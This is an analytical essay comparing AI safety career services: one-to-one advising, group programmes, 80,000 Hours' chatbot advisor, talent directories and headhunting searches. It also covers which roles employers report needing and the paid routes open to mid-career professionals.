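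The pilot would have been more informative if HIP had randomly assigned similar applicants to one version or the other. That would have shown how much the weekly sessions, the part that needs facilitators, add to the workbook.

### One call, or a chatbot

80,000 Hours gives most of its advisees a single call. An accepted applicant chooses an adviser, sends some extra information and talks through her options by video. The adviser may suggest vacancies or introduce her to experts and hiring managers. 80,000 Hours sometimes stays in touch afterwards. It is most interested in a second call when something has changed, for example when the advisee has explored several options and cannot choose between the last two.

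With so little time, the adviser has to work out during the conversation which introduction or piece of pushback is most likely to change what the person does next, as 80,000 Hours describes in *Open position*, a May 2026 job advertisement for advisers. By the end of their first year, new advisers should know two or three specialised areas well enough to disagree credibly with senior people who work in them. Mid-career clients need this more than students do, because they often know far more about their own field than the adviser does. 80,000 Hours also hopes to reach more senior people and to work out when a small grant would unblock a career move.

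A single call suits someone who is already making progress and needs a contact or a second opinion. It does little about most of the obstacles on Successif's list. An adviser can tell the engineer in one call that her skills are in demand, but would need a follow-up three weeks later to learn that she never sent the emails.

Software may fill part of that gap. In late 2025 80,000 Hours launched a test version of AdvisorBot, a chatbot that helped advisees prepare for calls, explore jobs and get advice. In September 2026 it opened the tool to everyone as its "AI advisor". *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and Cheng, 2026) explains that the advisor currently runs on Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, without any extra training. The advisor can search the job board, remember what a user has said in earlier conversations and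 send emails about approaching deadlines.

These reminders do some of what Successif's check-ins do, and they arrive even when advisers are busy. But people may feel less accountable to a chatbot, since it is easier to ignore an automatic email than to tell a person for the second time that you have done nothing.

The team tested the chatbot for false encouragement by writing scenarios in which a user correctly suspects that a job is too big a stretch for now, and checking that it did not offer meaningless reassurance. Successif's practice of giving permission guards against the opposite error, in which a capable person never tries. Both errors are common among career changers. A human adviser who has got to know someone over several calls is better placed to tell which error that person is making. A chatbot has only what the person has typed to go on, and modest people understate their abilities.

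Addison and colleagues acknowledge that the tool sometimes gives poorly calibrated answers, and recommend discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. They find that it helps users look for animal welfare jobs when asked, but tends to bring up AI safety when users ask which cause to choose. 80,000 Hours warns on the page that staff may review conversations, which may matter to someone who hasn't yet told her boss about her plans. 80,000 Hours might well turn the security engineer down for a call, but the tool would be easy to try that same evening. One user who had not been accepted for advising was glad that the tool made 80,000 Hours' approach available to more people.

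### How much staff time each client gets

The published figures allow only rough estimates. The ones below assume that a full-time employee works 450 hours a quarter.

In early 2026, 80,000 Hours had four advisers, who aimed to hold roughly 300 calls in total in the first quarter. That is about six hours of paid time per call, including preparation and all other work. The advertisement in May listed 10 to 12 conversations a week per adviser, which would be three to four hours of paid time per call. The difference could come from holidays and other duties, or from a more ambitious target in May.

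High Impact Professionals (HIP) had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff in both 2024 and 2025. It counted 130 IAP participants in 2024 and expected more than 200 in 2025. If staff had worked only on the IAP, they could have spent at most 22 hours on each participant in 2024 and about 14 in 2025. They also ran the talent directory and the pledge campaign, so the actual hours are lower.

| Service | Contact with other people | Paid staff time per client | Afterwards |
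|---|---|---|---|
| Successif advising | About two sessions on average, plus messages and a peer group | No figure | Continues until the move is complete |
| IAP | Nine hours of group sessions, plus one-to-one calls | Under 22 hours in 2024, under 14 in 2025 | Further group and alumni sessions |
| Career Impact Track | An accountability match | No figure | No figure |
| 80,000 Hours call | Usually one call | About 3 to 6 hours of an adviser's time | Contact in some cases |
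| 80,000 Hours AI advisor | None | Close to none | Automatic emails |

The estimates for HIP and 80,000 Hours are not quite comparable. HIP's covers its entire staff, while 80,000 Hours' covers only advisers and leaves out the staff who review applications and keep the organisation running. HIP also relies on unpaid work. Each volunteer facilitator spends at least nine hours in a group's sessions, and the participants spend many more hours advising one another. The IAP can give people far more contact than a single call because most of that contact costs HIP nothing.

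### Feeling helped and changing jobs

When Successif introduced itself in 2023, one reader who had worked at places that provided management training and coaching said that people there would say it had changed their whole approach. It was much harder to show that they had become better managers, and the reader was not sure that such praise predicted improvement. Career advisees could likewise feel more confident after every call and still be in the same job two years later.

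Feelings count for more, up to a point, where the obstacle is itself a feeling, as with giving permission. But if fear was the only thing stopping someone from applying, reducing it should lead to applications, and a service can check whether it did.

Satisfaction scores cannot settle whether advising is useful. Addison and colleagues report an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 for the AI adviser, from 911 responses, while advisees gave the human advisers at 80,000 Hours an average of 6.03 in 2024. Users rate the chatbot after its fourth message, when hardly anyone can have acted on its advice, and the rating question is about how they are finding the experience, not how useful it was. The chatbot may be as good as a human adviser, but it is more likely that people who have just received free and friendly attention tend to rate it at about six.

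At 80,000 Hours, 76% of advisees said they had changed their career plans to something with more impact. This is a somewhat better measure than a high rating, because a changed plan is closer to a changed job. But the change is still self-reported, and plans are easy to change while talking to someone who hopes you will change them.

Successif told another reader that it ran an anonymous survey twice a year, in addition to its 24 in-depth interviews, which covered about a quarter of the people it had advised by then. The interviews are a good way to learn which parts of the advice people used and where they got stuck. Their value as evidence that advising changes careers depends heavily on who agreed to talk, since people who have found a new job have a happier story to tell. Anonymity should make the survey answers more honest, but it also prevents Successif from matching an answer to a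 person and checking where she works a year later.

High Impact Professionals (HIP) addresses the objection more directly by following up with each group one and two months after the programme, surveying participants at six months and contacting them every six months after that. It keeps a record for each participant, so it can notice when a promising plan has not worked out. In its review of 2025, HIP removed a few career changes that it had already counted, because they had not happened.

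## How job-market research shapes which roles are recommended

Successif's advisers rely on continuous research on the AI job market to know, for example, whether AI companies need security engineers from banks. Staff read organisations' strategy documents, interview experts and people who work in AI, and follow developments in law, politics and technology. They keep the results in an internal database of the types of role they think could do most to reduce catastrophic risk.

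For each role, Successif works out a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which someone in the job would make a catastrophe less likely. The role's entry also covers its tasks, the skills and background it requires, the organisations where it would be especially useful, common interview questions, and a way to assess whether a candidate fits.

If a government began to require outside tests of powerful AI models before their release, Successif's staff would see that the law creates work for auditors. They could ask people who already test models what their work involves and whom they struggle to hire. An adviser could then use the finished entry on the role to tell a client who has audited banks for ten years which of her skills carry over and which she still has to learn. The entry's interview questions would go into her mock interviews.

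This method should be good at finding jobs that organisations already want to fill. It will be worse at finding useful work that nobody has started, because strategy documents and interviews mostly cover what existing organisations plan to do. Tracking changes in the law helps, since a new rule can create a need before any employer has written a job description.

### What Successif kept back

Successif published only part of the database in October 2023 because careerists might use the rest to win the same jobs. That reason makes sense for the interview questions and the tests of fit, since an employer learns less from a candidate who has rehearsed her answers. Successif also helps its own advisees rehearse, but it has at least screened them for motivation first.

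The reason is weaker for the list of roles and the theories of change. A careerist could use them to sound committed, but he could do that just as well with the free career reviews on the 80,000 Hours website, which explain why a path matters and what its drawbacks are. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 review, recommends senior management and operations jobs, for example, but warns that many of the employers are small enough to ask a senior hire to do some administrative work. Readers can dispute a published review, but nobody outside Successif can tell it that it has overrated a role, and an advisee might give up a well-paid job partly because of that rating.

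The secrecy also deprives the rest of the field of information. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, found "close to zero" public information on what policy and governance organisations need. Successif had announced research on those jobs two and a half years earlier. It could publish the roles and the reasoning, with a date on each entry, and keep the interview questions private.

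### The roles Successif and 80,000 Hours recommend

Successif's research led to training as well as advice. In late 2023 Successif began to prepare people for four career tracks:

- **Media advocacy** taught researchers and policy analysts to understand public opinion, publish opinion pieces, give interviews and handle hostile conversations.
- **Policy advocacy** covered dealing with policymakers and negotiating over proposals, including with people from other countries.
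- **Policy analysis** taught analysts to diagnose a problem, find a workable solution and defend it.
- **Governance research** dealt with choosing a method, doing the research and getting people to notice the findings.

Learners worked alone, though a person graded some of the exercises. Those who passed an optional exam got a certificate. The modules taught skills and left most of the theory to BlueDot and GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

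All four tracks were about influencing policy or public debate, and none would have taught someone to run an organisation or protect a computer system. *Some talent needs in AI governance*, also from 2023, suggests that this focus was partly right for its time. It described demand for governance researchers and for people who could build consensus and manage stakeholders so that a policy took effect. But it also described a lot of work for hardware engineers, security specialists and machine-learning experts, and Successif's tracks offered them little beyond lessons in presenting their findings.

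Successif has sometimes advised people to take a job outside AI risk work first. For example, it told someone who wanted to audit AI systems to start in ordinary auditing. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, an older list on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, similarly suggests that people who want to protect AI models but lack security expertise start in a junior job, probably not in AI. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several heads of AI safety organisations recommended startups for learning operations and engineering. These preparatory jobs mainly suit people early in their careers. Someone who has audited banks or run a startup for ten years already has that experience, and an adviser should have a strong reason before recommending another such job.

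80,000 Hours steers people more widely. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI-focused paths:

- governance and policy
- technical safety research
- fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the field and helping them to be useful there
- security
- hardware
- safety and governance work related to China
- macrostrategy research, on the largest questions about how the arrival of advanced AI might go
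- advocacy
- grantmaking

Operations management was on the same page, but under "other top paths", with journalism and US electoral politics. That placement is odd, given how often employers now ask for operations management.

The job offers that Successif reported in 2025 do not closely match either list. The school principal became a research manager, and the digital designer became a project director. Successif also mentions a consultant who was offered a research manager post at a technical organisation and an engineer who was offered a communications post. Three of the four offers were for management roles, and none was for a policy analyst or an advocate. Successif chose these examples, and it does not say how common such changes are compared with engineers or operations associates moving to the same job at a new employer. Still, the examples suggest that employers wanted people who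 could organise other people's work, which was not one of Successif's training tracks in 2023.

### What employers said they needed

Several groups have asked employers directly. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours ran the 2025 survey of 38 leaders. John Teichman of MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, drew on conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. For its review of management jobs, 80,000 Hours relies on its own survey and one by a grantmaker.

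| Source | Hardest people to find |
|---|---|
| Barnes | Chiefs of staff; people with policy experience; Mandarin speakers; European citizens who know about AI safety |
| MATS Research | Senior researchers who can supervise others; for governance, people who have worked in government |
| Kairos and Constellation | Generalists such as programme managers and recruiters; founders; communications staff; chiefs of staff; senior operations people with expertise in a field such as security |
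| 80,000 Hours | Chief operating officers; chiefs of staff; directors of operations; senior programme and people managers |

This is good news for experienced people, because most of these jobs involve managing or supervising. It also makes Successif's four reported offers look typical of what employers want. But the four rows are not independent. The survey that 80,000 Hours calls its own is presumably the one Barnes describes, and most of the groups that publish on talent shortages also train or recruit people. Kairos and Constellation announced a training programme for generalists in the same post that described the shortage of generalists. They may well have started it because the shortage is real, but numbers would help readers judge that.

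Kairos and Constellation say that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom between zero and five meet the core requirements. Those requirements include commitment to the mission and a fair knowledge of AI safety as well as general competence, so the figure doesn't show that there are few good managers. An excellent hospital manager, for example, could fail to meet the requirements.

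Their comparison of fellowship numbers is also less persuasive than it looks. They expect research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 and non-research fellowships to train about 300, or roughly one non-researcher for every seven or eight researchers. But they also estimate that the existing workforce has a few hundred non-researchers and a few thousand researchers, which is a similar ratio. The training figures show a shortage of non-researchers only if the field ought to have a larger share of them than it has now. It probably should if funding is about to grow as much as many people in the field expect, but that is a separate argument.

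#### Which experience counts

Kairos and Constellation draw a more useful distinction for advisers, between "hard ops" and "soft ops". Hard ops means finance, law, human resources and similar work, which an experienced outsider can usually do well enough. Soft ops means managing programmes or finding talent, which requires knowing the field well enough to spot the opportunities that matter. 80,000 Hours likewise finds that employers usually ask for less knowledge of AI safety when a job is well defined, such as building a human resources or IT system. The hospital's finance director may therefore be employable now, while its general manager, who is used to more authority, has more to learn first.

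Years of experience matter less than the services' case for mid-career people suggests. Several of Barnes's respondents thought one to three years building a relevant skill, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for roles outside technical research. Many organisations promote young staff into senior posts because they can't find outsiders who understand their thinking. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several years less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy.

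Experience counts for more in research and engineering. MATS Research found that technical organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they prefer to hire people who can set their own direction and work alone. Its interviewees thought that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed, and expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Experienced engineers should benefit from this for a while, but the forecast depends on AI taking over execution well before judgement, and it would be risky to plan a career around a long gap between the two.

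The evidence on governance roles is thin. MATS Research held fewer interviews about them, and the fullest public account of governance talent needs is three years old. Its interviewees agreed on one gap that a mid-career civil servant could fill: many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and reading teaches only part of it. But the civil servant may face limits that no adviser can remove. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that US and EU policy work often ties people to Washington or Brussels, and that some government posts require a particular citizenship, security clearance or degree.

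Grantmaking is harder to recommend to an outsider than its place on the 80,000 Hours list implies. Only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, according to an estimate in the same review, and they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for the large funder Coefficient Giving, predicts that philanthropists will want to spend tens of billions over the next several years. Yet one grantmaker said in an exchange reported in the review that a committed young person is usually a better choice than an experienced one from outside the field, since the young person can learn the job. Employers may therefore prefer younger applicants despite the shortage.

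The review is just as doubtful about finding fieldbuilders elsewhere, arguing that almost no pools of candidates with that experience exist outside the AI safety community. When a commenter questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since no professional community brings them together and their job titles probably don't mention fieldbuilding. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience in this work. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has about four million members and a chapter in every state. That reader's argument is more convincing. Someone who has built local chapters for a national charity knows a lot about recruiting and keeping volunteers, and a service for mid-career people could look for such candidates. They would still have to learn what the AI safety field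 needs, which took the author, who came from organising an EA community, a long time.

### Paid routes for senior people

Learning the field takes time, and a person with a mortgage may not be able to do it unpaid. A few programmes now pay experienced people while they learn or try out the work. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists several, including M3, a fellowship for senior security professionals. M3 grew out of the Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation started for generalists.

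The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until 22 November 2026, pays the most, equivalent to at least $350,000 a year. Most mid-career people could take it without changing how they live. The first round of the Generator Residency offered far less, $6,000 a month plus housing and travel, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. That is closer to a student's budget than a senior manager's, and Kairos and Constellation designed the residency mainly for ambitious junior people.

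MATS has its own residency for researchers who already have an agenda and can pursue it with little supervision. Larkin reports that it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, lasts six to 24 months and has up to 30 places a year. The next application window opens in March 2027. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in an office in London, Berkeley or Washington, which will rule out some people with families elsewhere.

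Others may prefer a programme they can do without resigning. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Security Fellowship* describes a four-month, part-time, remote research programme for experienced cybersecurity professionals, which took applications until January 2026. Lateral Workshop is shorter, a fully funded three-day programme for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Two Generator residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, describe it in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. In three days, a busy person can find out whether she wants to spend longer, though she won't become an expert.

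Most of these places are for researchers, engineers and security specialists. There are fewer paid ways into the field for the people employers say they most lack, such as chief operating officers. 80,000 Hours suggests that they try part-time consulting or contract work, which several hiring managers called underused and low-risk. For example, a chief operating officer could spend two months redesigning a small organisation's hiring process, and both sides would learn whether they wanted to keep working together.

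### Jobs at frontier AI companies

Many of the best openings for a security engineer are at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board that found nearly half the positions at AI companies called for information security skills. People who worry about AI disagree over whether a careers service should send anyone to these companies.

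Those in favour of working at AI companies can point out that some of the work, such as guarding a company's servers, can only be done from inside. MATS Research found that building safety measures into a company's products is a different job from safety research and cannot be studied from outside. The engineers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. If careful people refuse such jobs, the company will give them to people who care less about the risks.

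A model that produces fewer harmful outputs and still codes well is also a better product, and its sales help pay for the next, more powerful model. 80,000 Hours estimates that since 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their staff roughly five- to tenfold and their revenue more than thirtyfold, and it thinks the world will not be prepared if progress continues at this pace. Anyone who agrees has a reason to hesitate before helping either company grow. A person whose income depends on a company may also be slow to notice that it is acting badly, and slower to say so.

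The effect of a candidate joining an AI company depends largely on whom the company would hire otherwise. If it could soon hire somebody nearly as good, she neither speeds it up much nor makes it much safer. If good candidates are scarce, both effects are larger, and the adviser has to judge which is larger for that particular post. Security jobs look fairly good because guarding a model adds little to what it can do and helps keep it from thieves, who could remove its safeguards. Jobs making the next model more capable look bad. Policy jobs are harder to judge because the same person may draft a strong internal safety rule and later argue against a strong public one.

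The services are more relaxed about roles at frontier AI companies than the strength of the disagreement would suggest. Moneer, a career adviser at Successif, told a software developer that the direct ways to reduce AI risk include policy roles at AI companies, provided that they concern safety standards and internal governance. Successif's 2025 article on advising refers to "AI Risk Mitigation" organisations without specifying whether a safety team at a frontier company would count as one. 80,000 Hours lists vacancies at these companies on its job board and recommends AI security as a path, though its review of management jobs is about helping safety organisations to grow. When a participant takes a job at one of these companies, High Impact Professionals must also decide whether to count the move.

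It seems right to judge the role as well as the company. But a service that does this should publish which kinds of roles it would advise against, and its advisers should tell people that others in the field would advise against more of them. Someone who leaves a job at a bank and only then learns of this disagreement from a new colleague has reason to feel badly advised.

### Matching one engineer to three roles

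The table applies the fields of Successif's database to the bank's security engineer. The entries are illustrative, including the interview questions and the tests of fit.

| | Security engineer at an AI company | Security policy specialist at a think tank or agency | Manager of an AI security conference or fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the job reduces risk | Makes a powerful model harder to steal | Gets every company to meet a minimum standard | Brings more security experts into the field |
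| What she has | Fifteen years of defending systems that criminals want to enter | Long experience of working under financial regulators | Many contacts in bank security |
| What she lacks | Knowledge of how companies store and run models | Knowledge of how government makes rules | Knowledge of AI safety and the people in it |
| A possible interview question | How would you stop an employee with legitimate access from copying the model? | Which agency could enforce this rule, and who would oppose it? | Which good applicants would you turn away, and why? |
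| A test of fit | Plan the defence of a model and ask a specialist to find the holes | Turn that plan into two pages that a legislator's aide can use | Hold one evening meeting on AI for other banks' security staff |

The first job is the closest to what she does now, and she could apply for it while she fills the gap. M3 or a part-time security fellowship might help her fill it, and would introduce her to people who could recommend her. Demand may change, however. AI agents can already carry out expert-level cyberattacks, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats the effect on security jobs as an open question. Companies could need more defenders against better attackers, or software could take over much of the defending.

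If she decides against working for a frontier company, the policy job is the natural alternative. It would use her first-hand knowledge of which security rules banks really follow and which they satisfy only on paper. Few people in AI governance are likely to have that knowledge. The job could also mean a lower salary and a move to Washington or Brussels, so an adviser should ask about both before she spends months learning how legislation works.

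According to Kairos and Constellation, the third job is the hardest for employers to fill, but if she applied today, she would probably be one of the hundreds of applicants who don't meet the requirements. Applying makes more sense in two or three years, when she knows the field. Meanwhile, the two-page memo would take her a weekend, and if she hates writing it, she can rule out the policy job as well.

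## How directories and headhunters connect candidates with employers

Directories, headhunters and advisers try to connect AI safety organisations with people they need but don't know about, such as a security engineer at a bank. These candidates may not apply on their own, because busy people with good jobs rarely read every vacancy and some employers' needs never become vacancies. The services differ a great deal in how much information they have about the people they suggest.

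### A directory that employers search themselves

High Impact Professionals (HIP) built its Talent Directory from a sign-up form open to anyone who identified with EA and wanted to work at a high-impact organisation. It especially wanted working professionals, because it thought they were harder for the EA community to assess. Candidates could let HIP share their details privately with employers and other recruiters, whom it would tell to use them only for recruiting. They could also agree to a public listing on HIP's website, and could withdraw either consent later. Having separate consents matters to someone like the security engineer, whose boss might come across a public listing.

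High Impact Professionals (HIP) opened its directory in April 2023 with about 600 people. According to HIP's *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers*, each entry included the person's years of work experience, how much money and how many staff they had managed, which causes interested them, how long they had been engaging with EA, when they were available, and a LinkedIn page or CV. Anyone could browse the public version, and recruiters could apply for access to a password-protected version with more candidates and features. HIP kept separate lists of people who wanted to join a board, volunteer, or find partners for a new project.

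Recruiters can now filter by type and level of experience, causes, location and familiarity with EA, and then write to promising candidates. A think tank that wants a security policy specialist might filter for ten years' experience, an interest in AI and a home near Washington. If 40 people match, somebody still has to read all their CVs. The bank engineer would easily pass the experience filter, but a recruiter who also filtered for familiarity with EA would not see her.

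Employers can instead send a job description to High Impact Professionals (HIP), which replies with the profiles of suitable IAP participants and other strong candidates it knows. Employers have a little more evidence about a participant than about a stranger in the directory, because HIP selected her for the programme and a facilitator has seen her write a plan and start on it. This indicates motivation and persistence, but not technical skills such as defending a server.

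#### Top Candidates

The directory's best evidence about candidates comes from other employers. In *More Sharing of Top Candidates*, Friedrich (2025) asked organisations to nominate people who had got far in a hiring round, often to the last stage, without receiving an offer. Some employers include HIP's link in the rejection email they send to finalists. With the candidate's consent, her profile then lists the organisations where she was a finalist.

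An employer's nomination is much more useful than anything candidates write about themselves, because the employer has usually interviewed the candidate and may have seen her do a work test, a sample of the job. Nominating someone also takes almost no effort. By September 2025, more than 40 organisations had nominated over 200 people, about one in twenty of those in the directory. High Impact Professionals had not yet heard of a hire that came specifically through a nomination, but most nominations were only months old, and it often learns of hires months or years late.

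Until 2025, most nominations came from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. An AI company's security team can't learn much from the fact that someone nearly became a charity founder. Anaeli V., a mid-career operations professional who had applied for dozens of jobs, suggests in *What happens after the career advice* (2026) adding a few words on how each finalist did. This seems a good suggestion, because a note such as "Strong on systems, less experienced with budgets" would help an employer more than the name of an organisation.

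The feature also helps only people who have already applied somewhere and were nearly hired. An engineer who is just starting to look for work in the field has no employer to nominate her.

### Why a bigger directory can be harder to use

HIP's directory has grown steadily, by about 120 profiles a month between its launch and the end of 2025.

| Date | Profiles | Organisations using it |
|---|---|---|
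| April 2023 | About 600 | Over 20 |
| June 2023 | Over 750 | Over 100 |
| September 2025 | Over 4,000 | No figure |
| End of 2025 | Over 4,500 | Over 290 |

A larger directory helps employers with unusual requirements. Someone who needs a Mandarin speaker with ten years in chip manufacturing may find nobody in a directory of 600 people but two candidates in one of 4,500, and can use filters to find them in seconds. The larger directory helps much less when an employer wants a very good operations manager, because no filter can separate the very good ones from the rest.

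Strong candidates also find jobs sooner, and their profiles may remain in the directory afterward. Suppose that 100 people join a directory every month, 20 of them outstanding. The outstanding candidates take three months to find a job, the others take fifteen, and nobody deletes a profile.

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| People still looking | 1,020 | 1,260 |
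| Outstanding people still looking | 60 | 60 |
| Profiles per outstanding person still looking | 20 | 60 |

The directory has tripled in size, but it contains no more outstanding people who want a job. A recruiter who writes to people at random will mostly hear from those who have already changed jobs, or get no reply, and may stop using the directory after a few attempts. The problem is probably milder in practice, because many people in HIP's directory already have jobs and are in no hurry to leave, and some who have changed jobs would do so again for the right offer.

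HIP lets people update or remove their details, but someone who has just started a new job has little reason to remember. Emailing candidates every six months to ask whether they are still looking, and hiding the profiles of those who don't reply, would remove many of the outdated profiles. It would also reduce the number of candidates a directory can advertise, which may be why few directories do it.

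Stale profiles are easier to fix than uninformative ones. A candidate can truthfully write that she managed twelve people, but an employer can't learn from this whether any of them would work for her again. Modest candidates also undersell themselves in their profiles, as they do on application forms. HIP knew of 22 hires through the directory by September 2025. That is few for a list of 4,000 people, even if many hires went unreported, and weak information in the profiles is probably part of the reason.

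### How 80,000 Hours runs a search

80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of employers. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, describes the process in some detail.

Suppose a small AI safety organisation wants its first head of security. The hiring manager tells 80,000 Hours about the role, and software draws an initial list from a database of more than 16,000 people. A headhunter then talks to the manager for 15 to 30 minutes, reads the manager's comments on the list, or does both. The headhunter might learn from the conversation that the manager would happily hire someone without AI experience who has built a security team from scratch.

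The headhunting service is free. The headhunter uses Claude to write and adjust a rubric for scoring candidates. She reviews the 100 to 300 highest-scoring candidates, removes those not worth sending, and adds anyone else she thinks might fit. The hiring manager writes to the people on the shortened list, inviting them to apply or suggest someone else. The employer then runs its own hiring process.

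A search takes the headhunter two to five hours. If she spends half an hour with the manager and the rest reading 200 profiles, each gets between about half a minute and a minute and a half. Candidates therefore have to show their relevance quickly. She might pass over "Information security, 15 years", but she would probably consider "Built the team that stops staff from stealing customer data at a large bank", because it describes a problem that AI companies also have.

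Earlier experience suggests that the call with the hiring manager matters. In 2019 and 2020, when 80,000 Hours did this work mostly by hand, its recruiters held about 534 calls with possible candidates and drew up lists for roughly 174 roles. A member of that team later recalled that they had placed far fewer people when they had a contact at a large organisation but could not talk to the hiring manager. Some managers also set requirements that no real candidate met. The recruiter then had to find out which "essential" requirements the manager would drop, which is hard to do with a form.

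The same recruiter thought a headhunter needs to know whether a candidate cares about the problem the employer works on, has the skills, and would accept an offer. A CV mostly helps the headhunter judge skills. It seldom shows whether somebody would move her family to Washington for a lower salary.

### Automation, and the return of the headhunter

80,000 Hours restarted the service in 2023 and sent employers about 14 names per search that year and about 31 in 2024. In late April 2025, it launched an automated version. The hiring manager filled in a form, a language model produced a list, and a person checked the list and sent it within one or two working days. Staff time per search fell from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes.

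| Period | Searches | What 80,000 Hours counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 1,416 leads sent |
| 2024 | 129 | 3,960 leads sent |
| April to June 2025 | 100 | No figure |
| October to December 2025 | No figure | 647 "strong new leads" |
| April to June 2026 | 187 | Over 2,000 contacts by hiring managers |

The right-hand column mixes different measures. A lead sent is just a name on a list. A strong new lead is someone the hiring manager hadn't known about and decided to contact. The 2026 figure counts every time a manager contacted a suggested candidate, which could include people the manager already knew, so 647 and 2,000 don't show a tripling.

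The 100 searches in the spring of 2025 were more than double the previous quarterly record. But 80,000 Hours said it was unsure whether the automated lists were as good as those made by people, and staff still sifted some of them by hand. By the end of the year it had moved its effort back to searches in which a headhunter works with AI, because it had decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones, and that lessons from them would also improve the automated tool.

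This was probably the right decision. If a hiring manager spends five minutes on each of 31 names, it takes more than two and a half hours to review a list that 80,000 Hours produced in five minutes. A headhunter who spends three hours cutting the list to the ten best saves the manager most of that time, and the manager is more likely to trust the next list.

The most recent numbers fit this explanation. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, searches rose by 51% and contacts by hiring managers rose 2.7-fold, so contacts per search rose by almost 80%. Lucia De Santis, who coordinated a recruitment post for 80,000 Hours that August, also said that about three times as many candidates were contacted as in a typical quarter. Either better or longer lists would explain the rise. A message from a hiring manager is also only an early step towards a job, and the service had helped to place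 just over 40 people since the start of 2025.

A search again takes two to five hours of staff time, as it did at the start, but the headhunter can now consider far more people in that time. If all 187 searches in the quarter took that long, they required between 370 and 940 hours in total, the work of one or two full-time people. In mid-2025 the main limit on the service was the number of worthwhile jobs to search for. By August 2026, 79 organisations had used it in a single quarter and 80,000 Hours was receiving more requests than it could handle, so it advertised for up to two more headhunters.

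### The people who were never in the database

Even a perfect search can find only people who are in the database. 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another advertisement from August 2026, estimates a one in six chance that the person an employer hires was on the list it received. Roughly half of the people hired were never in the database, and the share is closer to two-thirds for the highest-priority searches.

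Put together, these estimates mean that out of every 60 people hired:

- about 10 were on the list
- about 20 were in the database, but 80,000 Hours did not suggest them
- about 30 were not in the database

Adding all 30 missing candidates to the database would still leave many of them overlooked. If headhunters still spotted one in three of the suitable people on file, they would suggest 10 of the 30 and miss 20. Better information about the people already in the database could lead to up to 20 more suggestions without adding any names. 80,000 Hours wants both more names and better information, and explains that it sometimes misses the right person because it knows too little about their experience, strengths or interests. Much of what makes someone a good fit, such as the quality of their work and the conditions in which they do well, is hard to see in a CV or on LinkedIn.

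Missing those 30 people also matters less than it may seem, because their employers hired them anyway, perhaps after they applied or because somebody on the staff knew them. The more serious loss is the candidate whom neither the employer nor the headhunter has heard of, and she doesn't appear in these figures because nobody hired her. A mid-career person from outside the field is especially likely to be in that position. So 80,000 Hours could raise the share of hires in its database by adding people who are already well known in AI safety, but that would help employers very little. The new database lead would do better to look for security staff at banks or directors of operations at hospitals.

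The advertisement leaves room for this, since the person hired is to work out which kinds of people employers most struggle to find, run campaigns to reach them, and make data-sharing agreements with fellowships and training programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of interest*, an earlier notice for a headhunting lead, describes a plan to find candidates through the career advisers' contacts. Searching those contacts works well for finding people who have already been in touch with 80,000 Hours, but it reaches few others.

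Gathering data on this scale has gone badly before. The 2019–2020 team used about a quarter of its capacity over two years to bring candidate data together, including on a project that it abandoned after several months. Cleaning and standardizing records took much longer than expected. Language models should make that part far easier now, but they don't remove the need for permission. 80,000 Hours wants to be able to explain where each piece of information came from and what the person concerned would expect. That will be hardest with the information most useful to employers, such as what a candidate's last manager thinks of her, because many candidates would be alarmed to learn that a careers charity had it on file.

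It is worth it for job-seekers to be in the database, but about half of the people who got these jobs were not in it, so nobody should wait for a headhunter to call.

### Introductions through an adviser

Successif's "opportunity matching" connects its advisees with jobs and training programmes, and Successif may introduce them to employers as part of its advising. In 2023 it also offered to help employers with niche projects and hard-to-fill vacancies. Employers could also submit research ideas, which a Successif trainee might take on as a final project. A research project is a low-commitment trial for both sides, much like the small volunteering jobs that Successif recommends.

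An adviser who introduces the bank engineer knows things about her that aren't in a database. The adviser has heard her explain why she wants to move, knows whether she did what she said she would between calls, and has probably asked what salary her family needs. Successif had also scored her application before the calls began. All this helps an employer judge whether she cares about the problem and would accept the job, which are hard to tell from a CV. It is weaker evidence of her security skills, since career advisers are seldom security experts.

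The method's weakness is its small scale. Successif had advised just over 200 people by July 2025, and many of them had presumably stopped looking, so it will often have nobody suitable for a particular vacancy. When a reader asked HIP in 2023 how it related to Successif, HIP said it would be excited to see Successif make matches from HIP's directory. That would be a sensible way around this problem, because the directory has thousands of people HIP knows little about, and Successif's staff are used to getting to know people.

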